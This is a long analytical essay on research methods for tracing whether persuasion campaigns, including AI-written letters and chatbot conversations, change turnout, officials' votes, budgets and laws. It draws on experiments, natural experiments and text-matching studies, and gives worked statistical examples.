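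The gain in trust is less certain because 12% of those assigned to the message didn't finish the survey, compared with under 1% of the control group, but it remained after Cao and Athey allowed for the dropouts. The fall in turnout was only just statistically significant. It was concentrated among moderate Republicans, and the researchers suggest that reassurance made them feel their own votes were less necessary.

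### Individuals and treatments

A surrogate can accurately predict how individuals will fare and still be a poor guide to which treatment works better. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from breast cancer. Drugs given before surgery remove all detectable cancer in some patients, whose later rate of relapse and other serious setbacks is 56% lower than that of other patients. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on how often this happened explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on later setbacks.

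The correlation of 0.18 in the second petition experiment also corresponds to about 3% of the variation, since 0.18 squared is about 0.03. The cancer figure is more precise, however, with a confidence interval that reaches 25%, compared with 62% for the petition figure.

Buyse and colleagues describe several ways a treatment's effect on a surrogate can fail to predict its effect on the outcome, and all have political equivalents. A treatment may affect the outcome directly, as when a chatbot tells a committed supporter where to vote. Some other factor may affect both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, people who follow politics closely may be more likely to express strong support for a policy and also more likely to write to their representative about it. A chatbot that got uninterested people to express equally strong support might produce few letters. Other people may also react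 to the surrogate. Doctors treat a patient more aggressively when a tumour persists, and a party that sees its support fall in a poll may spend more on advertising, which can cancel out the original shift before election day.

Some surrogates work. In eight trials of drugs for one type of breast cancer, a treatment's effect on survival without a relapse explained 85% of the variation in its effect on overall survival. But even a good surrogate can become less reliable as conditions change. In advanced bowel cancer, the effect on a different surrogate explained 98% of the variation in the effect on overall survival when patients had few options after their first treatment failed, and 46% in a later analysis, when they had more. Even if researchers showed that attitudes predict action well for television advertisements or door-to-door canvassing, they would need to test the relationship again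 for chatbots.

### Predicting votes from several survey answers

A single survey answer is unlikely to capture all of a campaign's effects, but several together might. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to combine short-term measures into one prediction of a long-term outcome. Researchers first use older data that include both the measures and the outcome to derive a formula that predicts the outcome from the measures. They then apply the formula to everyone in a new experiment and compare the average predictions for the treatment and control groups.

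Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme in California. Using employment records from the first six quarters, they could have estimated the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than if they had waited for the full nine years of data.

For turnout, researchers could use an earlier survey linked to official voting records. The invented figures below are based on a single survey question to keep the arithmetic short. A real index would also include questions on other topics, such as past voting and interest in politics.

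| Answer to "Will you vote?" | Share who voted in the earlier election | Control group in the new experiment | Group that talked with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly | 80% | 40% | 45% |
| Perhaps | 50% | 40% | 38% |
| Probably not | 20% | 20% | 17% |
| Predicted turnout | | 56.0% | 58.4% |

The index predicts that the chatbot raises turnout by 2.4 points. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the assumptions behind such an estimate. The first is that the treatment and control groups are comparable, which random assignment ensures. The second is Prentice's condition, that the measures capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. This condition fails if the chatbot makes people more willing to say they will certainly vote without changing what they do, or if it makes them more likely to vote without changing their answers. The third is that the answers have the same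 relationship with voting in both datasets. This could fail if the earlier survey interviewed ordinary voters by telephone and the new one paid volunteers to talk with a chatbot.

An index for letters to officials would be harder to build than one for voting. Governments keep records of who voted, but researchers would have to link survey answers to letters held in hundreds of separate offices. An index for laws would need older data from many councils or legislatures, with a measure of public opinion and a decision from each. It would still miss the policy effect in the wood-stove example, where public opinion did not change. The index could also include the number of letters, but researchers would then have to measure action as well as attitudes.

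### Donations, commitments and turnout

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured both beliefs and behaviour in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They recruited 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India for experiments on public policy, investment and health. Some participants talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, instructed to argue for one side, and others read a set of cards that also favoured one side. The researchers then asked participants to make commitments, some of which appeared to cost them money.

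On public policy, the conversations changed beliefs more than the cards did and got more people to agree to sign a petition, but donations did not detectably differ. On health, where participants chose between two fictitious supplements, only beliefs differed. On investment, the conversations changed beliefs and made people more willing to stake part of a bonus on their choice, but no more likely to ask for a financial adviser.

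The petition result is not fully independent of participants' beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues always offered a petition that matched the participant's final opinion, and counted a signature only if the petition also matched the side the model or cards had argued for. If a participant switched to that side, a signature that would not otherwise have counted could count. The donation measure worked the same way, which makes the lack of a detectable difference in donations more striking. The petitions and organisations were fictitious, although participants didn't know this, and signatures were to be anonymous. Signing therefore required less commitment than in the British experiments, where people gave their names to real campaigns.

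In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), AI-written letters about climate change from an imagined future person or future child had no detectable effect on parents' support for climate policies or their donations to a reforestation charity. Personalising the letters made no detectable difference. These results are consistent with attitudes predicting action but provide little support for it, because a weak message would leave both unchanged whether or not they were related.

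How long an effect lasts matters more for some actions than for others. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* followed up with its participants after about four and a half months and found that neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. In separate experiments, the AI's effect on political attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. Signatures and donations still count if the people who gave them lose interest the next day, but a campaign that wants votes has to persuade people close to the election or keep persuading them.

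Evidence on AI and voting consists mostly of stated intentions. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a 2024 experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, in which people who used an AI voter guide reported a greater intention to vote. The guide used nonpartisan information and was not designed to persuade, so any effect was mobilisation. The reported result does not include how many participants voted.

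Field experiments without AI give reason for caution. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* reports on a campaign that Thad Kousser and colleagues studied among conservative voters in Texas during the 2024 presidential election. Similar messages had produced large gains in trust in survey experiments, but the campaign raised neither turnout nor general confidence in elections. It may have slightly increased trust in postal voting. The survey experiments therefore failed to predict even how people would answer surveys after a real campaign.

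Mobilisation messages can work in ordinary life, but their effects on voting are usually small. In a national experiment, text messages raised turnout in the 2018 US midterms by 0.25 percentage points, according to Northeastern University. Researchers would need about 640,000 people in each group to detect an effect that small reliably, based on the sample-size formula given earlier. Each group would be more than a hundred times the size of Velez and colleagues' eight-week chatbot experiment.

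## How can a law or decision be traced to a persuasion campaign?

A turnout study may need hundreds of thousands of voters, and there are far fewer laws and budgets to study than voters. To trace a law or budget to a campaign, researchers have to estimate what the institution would have decided without the campaign. They can assign campaigns at random, look for a chance event that assigned them almost at random, compare places with and without a campaign over time, search a law for the campaign's wording, or reconstruct a single decision from documents and testimony.

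### Randomising officials and districts

In a field experiment, a researcher randomly picks half of a group of officials or districts to receive a campaign, and later compares what the two halves did. The difference estimates the average effect of being targeted. Researchers have done this with messages to legislators. King, Schneer and White instead randomised the week in which groups of American news outlets ran stories on a policy.

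Randomly choosing which legislators a campaign targets is far easier than randomly choosing whole legislatures, but it measures the campaign's effect on votes rather than on whether a bill becomes law. Suppose a campaign targets 50 randomly chosen members of a 100-seat legislature. Thirty of them vote for a bill, as do 25 of the other 50, and it passes 55–45. The campaign apparently added five votes, without which the bill would have tied at 50–50 and failed. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about five votes to a gain of about 15, so the bill might have passed anyway. The estimate also assumes that the campaign affected only the members it targeted. If those members persuaded some of the other 50, the campaign added more than five votes.

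Experiments can only measure campaigns that researchers are able and willing to run, and the effect of a single emailed briefing may not match that of a year of lobbying. Sending officials AI-written letters from imaginary constituents also misleads them about what the public wants, which is a good reason to keep such experiments small.

### How many decisions a study needs

Suppose a campaign raises a bill's chance of passing from 10% to 15%. This is a large effect, since half as many bills again would become law. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a researcher needs this many decisions in each group:

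n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the chances of passage without and with the campaign. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.15:

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680

The study therefore needs about 1,360 bills in total. The earlier shortcut, 4/d², would give 1,600 per group because it assumes the outcome happens about half the time, which is when results vary most.

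The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent, which bills in the same legislature are not. They share a majority party, a budget and a calendar. If a researcher assigns whole legislatures to a campaign or to the control group, the required number of bills grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of bills per legislature and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of bills in the same one. With 50 bills per legislature and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 3.45. Each group then needs about 2,350 bills from 47 legislatures, or 94 legislatures altogether, and the United States has only fifty states. The researcher could instead randomise bills within each legislature, but bills compete for time, so helping one may hurt another in the control group.

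A smaller study can be worse than none. If a study covered one bill in each of the fifty states, with 25 bills per group, an estimate would have to be at least about 18 percentage points in either direction to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 5 points, any significant estimate would be more than three times the true effect or in the wrong direction.

The most practical solution is to measure something that varies more finely than whether a law passes, such as a legislator's voting record or a county's spending. These measures provide more cases, and because past behaviour largely predicts them, small departures from the prediction are easier to detect.

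### Varying the share of people a campaign reaches

Researchers can measure spillovers by varying the share of each place's population that a campaign targets. They randomly assign each place a share, called its saturation level, and then randomly choose which of its neighbourhoods to target. Some places receive no campaign.

Suppose a party's average vote is as follows:

| Type of town | Targeted neighbourhoods | Untargeted neighbourhoods |
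|---|---|---|
| No campaign | | 40% |
| Campaign covers 20% of the town | 44% | 40.5% |
| Campaign covers 80% of the town | 47% | 43% |

If a researcher compared neighbourhoods only within the towns with 80% coverage, the campaign would seem to have added 4 points in targeted neighbourhoods. Compared with towns that had no campaign, it added 7 points in targeted neighbourhoods and 3 points in untargeted ones. The average effect across the whole town is therefore 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.2 points, almost twice the 3.2 points (0.8 × 4) that the comparison within towns implies.

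*Mass Political Information on Social Media*, by Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues, used this design in Mexico's 2018 municipal elections. A Mexican organisation, Borde Político, turned official audits of local government spending into nonpartisan Facebook advertisements. J-PAL's *Impacts of Nonpartisan Political Information on Electoral Accountability in Mexico* describes the advertisements as 26-second videos about the extent of irregularities in each municipality's spending. The study covered 128 municipalities, and the campaign targeted either 20% or 80% of the electorate in those that received it.

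Where the audits found the least wrongdoing, the governing party's vote share rose by 6 to 7 percentage points in the targeted precincts, according to *Can Facebook help to keep politicians in check?*, a summary from IAST, a research institute in Toulouse. The effects were largest in municipalities with 80% coverage, where they extended to precincts the campaign had not targeted. The researchers attribute this to voters talking to each other, because they found no sign that politicians or other media had responded to the advertisements. Williamson's *How non-partisan social media ad campaigns can improve electoral accountability* says more generally that the campaign persuaded both people who engaged with the information and people who encountered it through others.

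An experiment that randomised only individual Facebook users would have missed much of this effect, and its results might have suggested that the advertisements did little. However, election results are not policy. To find out whether the advertisements changed how municipalities spent money, researchers would have to follow the same 128 governments for years, and 128 is a small sample for a budget study. The saturation design also assumes that advertisements in one municipality don't affect voters in another. If voters in a town without advertisements heard about them from relatives in a town that had them, the estimates would be too low.

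It's unclear how far the result applies to AI persuasion. The advertisements gave people official information about their own local government, and earlier studies of partisan online advertisements in richer countries found only small effects.

### Rain on protest day

When researchers can't randomise exposure to a campaign, they can sometimes use a natural experiment, in which an event outside anyone's control exposes some places to the campaign more than others. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) studied the Tea Party, an American conservative movement that held rallies in more than 500 places on 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing taxes. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended. Simply comparing places with large and small rallies would be misleading, because conservative places probably had both larger rallies and more conservative politicians.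 The study instead compared places where it rained that day with places where it didn't, since rain could reduce attendance whatever a place's politics.

The researchers compared 588 counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with 2,170 that had less. Rainy regions may differ politically from dry ones, so the researchers compared counties with similar historical chances of rain in April. The rainy and dry counties had voted similarly before the rallies. Rain cut the share of residents who protested that day by 0.082 percentage points, about half the average. In the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives, the share of residents who voted Republican was 1.04 points higher in the dry counties.

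Dividing one figure by the other gives the effect per protester:

1.04 / 0.082 ≈ 12.7 extra Republican votes

The full statistical model gives 12.6. This is an instrumental variable estimate, with rain as the instrument. It's valid only if rain affected votes solely by keeping protesters away, which is called the exclusion restriction. Madestam and colleagues admit that this may not hold. Rain may also have made those who came less enthusiastic, or discouraged television crews, and those effects would be wrongly attributed to the number of protesters. The comparison between rainy and dry places doesn't depend on this assumption, but it measures the effect of good rally weather rather than of each protester.

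The researchers used that simpler comparison to measure the effect on policy. The American Conservative Union, a lobbying group, scores each member of Congress from 0 to 100 by how often they vote for the conservative side on selected bills. In 2010, members from districts with dry rallies scored 3.2 to 4.3 points higher than members from districts with rainy ones. The score covered 24 votes, each worth about 4.2 points, so the difference was roughly one extra conservative vote per member. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican was about 85 points.

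A difference this small was detectable among 435 members because their past scores, party and districts explained about 96% of the variation in their 2010 scores. The standard test put the probability of such a result by chance at under 1%, but this overstates the certainty because rain falls on whole regions at once, so the 435 districts amount to far fewer independent cases. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using rain on other April days between 1980 and 2008, which could not have affected the rallies. About 3% of those days produced a larger apparent effect on the 2010 scores in the expected direction, and about 9% produced a larger one in either direction.

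The estimated effect on retirements also looks too large. Dry weather apparently made Democratic members 9.4 percentage points more likely to retire, but only 4.7% of all Democratic members retired. Most of the country was dry that day, so the retirement rate in rainy districts would have to be close to or below zero to produce that gap, unless those districts differed in other ways.

The study provides good evidence that a campaign can change how legislators vote, but it doesn't identify any law that passed or failed as a result. According to the study, many bills would have passed regardless. The design also cannot detect effects that the rallies had equally in every district. If national television coverage of the rallies moved every member of Congress to the right by the same amount, comparing rainy districts with dry ones would not reveal the shift.

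### Channel numbers and local budgets

Studies of cable news have traced persuasion to government budgets. *How Cable News Reshaped Local Government* (Ash and Galletta, 2023) found that exposure to the conservative Fox News channel reduced what American local governments collected and spent. People in conservative places watch more Fox News anyway, so the study relied on differences in the channel's number, which affects viewing but should be unrelated to local politics. Viewers who flick through channels tend to start at 1 and stop at something they like, so a channel gets more viewers at 25 than at 65. Cable companies mostly gave new channels the next available number and rarely changed it.

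Galletta and Ash's 2019 draft of the study related the gap between the channel numbers of Fox News and its liberal rival MSNBC in 2006 to local budgets in 2007, across 2,334 counties. Where Fox's position relative to MSNBC was about 14 places better (one standard deviation), local revenue was 1.4% lower and spending was 0.7% lower. The draft also reports a 16% fall in revenue for each standard deviation increase in Fox viewing relative to MSNBC. This figure comes from the same data, since a 14-place change in position changed relative viewing by only about 0.09 standard deviations, and 1.4% divided by 0.09 is roughly 16%. The 1.4% figure is safer because channel numbers alone did not change viewing by anything close to a full standard deviation in the data.

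The researchers tested whether channel numbers were as arbitrary as they seemed. The numbers did not predict budgets before the two channels launched in 1996, earlier Republican vote shares, or the kinds of residents who tend to prefer lower spending. In Texas, a better channel position for Fox predicted more support for tax cuts in three 2007 referendums, but not in three held in 1997, when the channels were still new.

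The results were less reassuring when the researchers estimated the same relationship for each of the fifty most popular channels. Nickelodeon, a children's channel, had a larger estimated negative effect on revenue than Fox News, and ESPN and the Food Network had larger positive effects than MSNBC. Children's programming is unlikely to reduce local government revenue. Some of these results are presumably chance, but channel numbers may also reflect something about a county that affects its budget. The estimates for the news channels persisted when the researchers controlled for the general pattern of other channels' positions.

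The final version of Galletta and Ash's study covers 2,521 counties and focuses on Fox News. In its online appendix, a higher channel number for Fox, and therefore fewer viewers, was associated with about 1.2% more county revenue and 1.4% more spending. These figures appear to be for an increase of one standard deviation in channel number, or about 12 places.

The draft and the published study both found an effect on budgets, but they explained it differently. The draft found that cable news made no difference to which party won in 680 city elections, so it attributed the budget changes to voters' preferences. The published study found that Fox News improved local Republicans' chances and also changed campaign agendas and voters' views. A natural experiment can give good evidence that persuasion affected policy while leaving it unclear how.

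It also estimates the effect only for people whom the accident influenced. Channel numbers matter most to viewers who watch whatever they come across. These viewers may be easier to persuade than committed ones, who would find Fox News at any number.

### Comparing changes over time

When there is no convenient accident, researchers can compare how treated and untreated places changed. Suppose ten towns have a campaign for more parks, and their average parks budget rises from $100 to $108 per resident. In similar towns with no campaign, it rises from $90 to $95. The estimated effect is

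(108 − 100) − (95 − 90) = $3 per resident

This method, called difference-in-differences, allows the two sets of towns to start with different budgets. It assumes that their budgets would have risen by the same amount without the campaign. Researchers can check whether the budgets moved in parallel in earlier years, but that doesn't prove they would have continued to do so.

The assumption is doubtful for political campaigns because sponsors choose where to run them. If a group campaigns in towns where support for parks is already growing, the method will count increases that would have happened anyway as effects of the campaign. If the group campaigns where councils are about to cut parks, the method can make a successful campaign look ineffective.

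Cable news offers a somewhat better comparison, because Fox News had to make separate deals with local cable companies and so reached different places at different times. According to Galletta and Ash, Clinton and Enamorado found that members of Congress from districts that got Fox News early were more likely to vote against President Clinton's position in 1999 and 2000, but not in 1997 and 1998. Other researchers reanalysed the data and found the effect only among members with many Republican voters in their districts, and only shortly before elections.

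Estimates from this method can depend heavily on what researchers control for. Galletta and Ash's appendix compares 2,964 counties by the share of residents who could receive MSNBC. In the simplest version, a one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with spending growth that was 2.4 percentage points higher between 1997 and 2002. After the researchers controlled for the availability of other channels, the difference was 0.9 points and no longer statistically significant. With controls for population and earlier budget trends, it was 0.6 points. The difference in the simplest version was therefore probably due to something other than MSNBC.

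### Matching a campaign's words to a law's

Legislators and regulators sometimes copy what campaigners send them. Researchers can search bills for passages from an interest group's model law, or compare public comments with the final text of a regulation. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) compared 42.3 million comments with 22,400 final rules from 44 American agencies. It used language models to divide the rules into provisions and the comments into claims. Search software then proposed pairs that seemed to concern the same thing, and a language model judged the likelier pairs.

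When agencies modified a provision, the final text used wording from 10.8% of the matched comments and paraphrased another 11.8%. For provisions that agencies had added since the proposal, the figures were 26% and 32%. These percentages exclude comments on text that agencies never changed. In the rules for which Spangher and colleagues had both the proposed and final versions, agencies left 80,246 proposed provisions unchanged and modified only 12,466, so the typical comment has a much smaller chance of ending up in a rule than these percentages suggest.

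Text matching relies on the assumption that similar wording came from the campaign, but a regulator and a trade association may both have taken a phrase from the same court ruling, or the regulator may have written it before the association's comment arrived. Distinctive wording is better evidence of copying than technical language, and a copied mistake is better still. Even if the regulator did copy the text, it might have adopted the same policy in its own words without the campaign, which would mean the campaign influenced the drafting but not the decision.

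The method also misses any influence that leaves no text. Agencies dropped 70,279 proposed provisions from the same set of rules, and a deletion contains no wording to match. Delays and abandoned proposals are just as hard to trace this way.

AI makes text matching harder because it can easily reword a message. To keep mass campaigns from dominating their data, Spangher and colleagues grouped near-identical comments with an algorithm that compares their wording. This works well on template letters, but if software words each of 15,000 letters differently, the algorithm may treat them as 15,000 separate comments. Matching by meaning can still connect a reworded letter to a provision, but it can't distinguish a sponsor's argument from the same argument made by someone who thought of it independently. It also makes more mistakes than searching for exact phrases. People who checked 70 of the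 model's judgments about whether an agency took up a comment's wording agreed with 80% of them.

### Reconstructing a single decision

Policymakers and journalists often want to know about one particular law, which an average over many counties can't explain. Process tracing is a method for explaining a single case. The researcher lists rival explanations for a decision, works out what evidence each would have left, and looks for that evidence in minutes, drafts, emails and interviews.

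In the wood-stove example from the first section, two members of a regional board changed sides after receiving thousands of letters written by software, and the rule failed 5–6. The letters may have changed their votes. Other possible explanations are that the board's staff produced a higher cost estimate or that the manufacturers had promised to build a factory in the region.

A "hoop test" looks for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true. The letters can't have caused the switch unless they arrived before it. If the minutes show that both members had announced their opposition a week before the first letter arrived, the letters didn't cause the switch. If the letters did come first, they may have caused it, but other explanations are still possible.

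A "smoking gun" test looks for evidence that would be very surprising if the explanation were false, such as a private message in which a member tells an aide that the rule is good but that so many letters have made it impossible to vote for. Such a message would be strong evidence, but its absence would mean little because few officials write such things down. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named the two tests.

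The difference comes down to probability. By Bayes' rule, new evidence changes the odds that an explanation is true as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if true / chance of the evidence if false)

The table gives invented probabilities for the wood-stove case. The researcher in this example initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the letters changed the votes.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the letters changed the votes | Chance if they did not | New probability if found | New probability if not found |
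|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters arrived before the switch (hoop test) | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Private message blaming the letters (smoking gun) | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

Strong evidence that one of the two members switched because of the letters could be enough to show that the letters changed the outcome. If only the other member had switched, the rule would have passed 6–5.

Process tracing depends on honest records, and officials often have reasons not to keep them. *Policy Influence* quotes a notice in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, told commenters that it must decide on the facts and the law rather than on how many people take each side. An agency that was swayed by the number of comments would therefore have a legal reason to record a different justification. Elected officials are tempted to exaggerate public pressure instead. A legislator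 who switched positions to please a donor might attribute the change to thousands of letters from the public.

The method can also fail if the list of explanations omits the true one, and researchers must use their judgement to estimate the probabilities. A convincing account of one decision is weak evidence of how often campaigns succeed, particularly since researchers tend to study cases where something dramatic happened.

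### What AI makes harder

Most of these methods require researchers to know who ran a campaign and whom it reached. AI-written text often has no visible author, and software designed to detect it makes errors. Suppose a researcher uses a detector to compare how officials respond to AI-written and human-written letters. If 70% of the letters labeled AI-written and 30% of those labeled human-written are actually AI-written, and the errors are unrelated to how officials respond, the measured difference will be 0.7 − 0.3, or 40%, of the real one. A real difference of 5 percentage points would be measured as 2, and detecting it would take about six times as many letters as with accurate labels.

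Finding an untouched comparison group is harder still. Fox News spread from one cable system to the next over several years, but a company can change a chatbot's instructions for all its users overnight. Some cities have more chatbot users than others, but those cities probably differ in education, age and income too. Even a fair comparison between a city where 60% of people use a chatbot and one where 50% do would measure only the effect of the extra 10 percentage points. The company could solve the problem by introducing a change in randomly chosen cities first, but outside researchers usually can't.

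Persuasion also reaches comparison groups indirectly. *Media Slant is Contagious* (2022) found that Fox News's influence spread to local newspapers, whose coverage moved to the right even on local subjects such as schools and hospitals. This suggests that the newspapers were doing more than borrowing national stories. Someone who treated newspaper readers without cable television as unexposed would therefore have underestimated the channel's effect. Chatbot users could spread arguments in the same way, through articles, speeches and letters they write with a chatbot's help.

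When persuasion is cheap, several campaigns are also likely to target the same decision, and opposing ones may cancel out. An experiment can separate their effects by randomly assigning places to one campaign, the other, both or neither. But testing whether a campaign has less effect when the other side is also campaigning takes about four times as many decisions as measuring the campaign's average effect, if the reduction is as large as that average effect. In the example of a bill's chance of passing, that is about 5,400 decisions instead of 1,360.

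### Which methods suit which outcomes

| Method | Outcomes it suits | Main assumption | Outcomes it suits poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomising officials | Individual votes, replies, meetings, bill sponsorship | Targeted officials don't influence the others | Whether a particular law passes |
| Randomising districts | Election results, local budgets, council decisions | Campaigns don't cross district borders | National laws |
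| Varying saturation | Election results and other outcomes recorded by neighbourhood | Spillovers stay within each town or city | Decisions by a single national body |
| Natural experiments | Legislators' voting records, local budgets, election results | The accident affects the outcome only through the campaign | Recent campaigns with no such accident |
| Before-and-after comparison with untreated places | Budgets and laws across many states or towns | Treated and untreated places would have changed alike | Campaigns that reach everywhere at once |
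| Text matching | Wording of bills and regulations | Similar wording came from the campaign | Deletions, delays and proposals that never appeared |
| Process tracing | One law, rule or vote | Records are revealing and the list of explanations is complete | The average effect of many campaigns |

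## Do lawmakers and other officials respond to AI-written messages?

In the best-known experiment on AI-written mail, American state legislators answered emails written by a language model almost as often as emails written by students. The experiment measured replies, so it can't show whether the emails changed anyone's vote. Studies that didn't involve AI have measured votes and policies. Some found that a handful of messages from constituents made a large difference, and others found that professional lobbying made none.

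### An experiment with 32,398 emails

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, ran the experiment in 2020 and published it in 2023. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters to legislators on six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health and education. According to Blackwood (2023), in *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*, the researchers then trained GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, on 12 letters, one for each side of each issue. They used it to generate 100 new letters for each side of each issue, 1,200 in all.

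Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023) describes how researchers sent legislators emails written by humans and by AI. The researchers first phoned about 30 legislators' offices in seven states to ask how much email arrived each week, so they could choose a pace that would not look like spam. They invented senders by combining common first names from Social Security records with common surnames from the census. A program then sent about 7,100 legislators roughly five emails each, one every other day, randomly varying the political slant and whether the author was a human or an AI.

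Legislators replied to 17.3% of the emails written by students and 15.4% of those written by GPT-3. The gap of 1.9 percentage points was statistically significant. If each email counts as an independent observation, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.1 to 2.7 points.

The gap in reply rates between human-written and GPT-3-written messages varied by issue. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Kreps and Kriner report almost identical rates on gun control and health. GPT-3's messages had a slightly higher reply rate on education, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Their rate was about 4 percentage points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

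Some of the replies were personal. One legislator thanked "Margaret", supposedly a 15-year-old girl whose friend had had an abortion, for supporting access to reproductive health care. Another heard from "Rebecca Johnson", who claimed to be a single father. The legislator asked about the name, but agreed with the letter and asked to meet. AI-written and human-written letters are easy to confuse, even for people who know about the experiment. The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* prints the openings of two letters against gun control, but its labels for which is human and which is by GPT-3 are the reverse of Kreps and Kriner's.

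Students wrote the human letters, which also went out under invented names. Several legislators said afterwards that they ignored emails that didn't mention the district or came from a name they didn't recognise, which would have led them to ignore both kinds of letter. The experiment therefore compares GPT-3's prose with students' prose, and does not show how either would fare against a letter from a real constituent.

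### What a reply measures

Kreps and Kriner treat a reply as a sign that the office found the letter credible, reasoning that busy legislators wouldn't answer something robotic or nonsensical. This is plausible, but a reply is a surrogate outcome, fairly distant from an effect on policy. A legislator can answer politely and vote the other way. An office can also count an AI letter without answering it. The former member of Congress who wrote the New Republic article usually received a tally of constituents' emails and calls in briefings before a vote, and such a tally could have included unanswered AI letters.

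Many replies require little thought. A writer for PoliticsHome, a British political news site, described a test in which 63% of MPs sent a holding response to an emailed policy question and 46% sent a substantive one. AI reduces the effort further. In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023), 120 people acted as legislative staff answering constituents' emails. Those who could request a complete AI draft worked faster, mostly by editing it. As more offices work this way, a reply becomes weaker evidence that anyone took the message seriously.

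The experiment also did not test the effect of volume, which is the main thing AI adds to a letter campaign. Each legislator received about five emails, on different issues and from both sides of politics. A real campaign would send hundreds about one bill, all on the same side. Hundreds of letters might be far more persuasive than five, or they might alert the office to the campaign.

GPT-3 is now several generations out of date. A current model would rarely make mistakes such as naming a single father Rebecca, and it can write in a casual style when asked. Officials have also changed, since few in 2020 would have suspected that a computer had written a heartfelt letter. Better writing should raise the reply rate, but greater suspicion should lower it, so the 2020 figures are a poor guide to the rate today. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a newer model. *The Second Order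 Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) proposes a related study of how people's attitudes and behaviour change once they know that AI may have drafted a message.

Ethical concerns may be one reason no one has repeated the Cornell project. It went through an extra review because it deceived legislators, and the researchers told them about it afterwards. Daniel Linville, a member of West Virginia's legislature, still objected. Erickson's column *There probably needs to be a law* gives Linville's side, although it wrongly describes all the letters as AI-written. Many state legislators have other jobs and share limited staff, so answering an imaginary constituent takes time from real ones. The emails drew roughly 5,300 replies, which would be about 440 hours of work at five minutes each.

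The practice is still common in political science. In *Legislator Responsiveness to Racialized Constituencies in Mexico*, Múzquiz and Alcocer (2025) emailed all 626 of Mexico's federal legislators in the name of simulated constituents to see whether the constituents' ethnicity affected the replies.

### Constituents' messages and recorded votes

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University avoided most of this problem by studying real campaigns, with the permission of the coalitions that ran them. The coalitions asked actual citizens to contact randomly selected legislators who represented them. Bergan could then look up how every legislator voted.

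The first of these experiments, published in 2009, used email in New Hampshire. According to the essay *Writing Your Representatives*, legislators in the treatment group received about three messages each, and their support for the bill was 20 percentage points higher than in the control group. The second used phone calls in Michigan. In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) estimate that contact from constituents raised support for a bill by about 12 percentage points. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) adds that the effect did not depend on a legislator's party or gender, or on how competitive the district was.

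Both results were statistically significant, but state legislatures are small, and Michigan's has only 148 members. If a vote splits them evenly and a researcher compares one random half with the other, a 12-point difference has a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 28. Controlling for party and past votes narrows the interval, as it did in the study of the Tea Party rallies. Even so, significant results from experiments this small tend to be overestimates, so the true effects are probably smaller than 20 and 12 points. Effects half as large would still matter, because many bills pass by a few votes.

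Constituents' opinions can also affect a vote when someone else reports them to the legislator. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about spending proposals the governor had put to a special legislative session. They sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. The study covered only one session in one state, so its estimate is also imprecise.

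The information used in New Mexico was true. An official who changes a vote because of a genuine poll might also change it because of a false one, or because of many letters that seem to provide the same information. No experiment has tested this on a live vote, and such an experiment would be hard to justify.

### Lobbyists' briefings and research for mayors

AI can also help people write briefings, which try to influence officials with facts about a policy rather than with voters' opinions. The evidence on whether briefings work is mixed.

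Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023, *The Limits of Lobbying*) ran four field experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. They randomised which legislators received the lobbyists' expertise, one of the standard explanations for their influence, and found no effect in any experiment. Legislatures have few members, so a null result is as imprecise as a positive one and doesn't rule out a shift of a few points. But four null results together are a reason to doubt that a briefing usually moves votes by anything like 20 points.

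Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, got a very different result from experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the findings of evaluations of public programmes, valued studies with larger samples more, and revised their beliefs when they heard the findings. In another, telling some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

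This is a policy effect in the full sense. The statistical evidence for it is also stronger than in the studies of American legislators, because Brazil has more than 5,000 municipalities to study.

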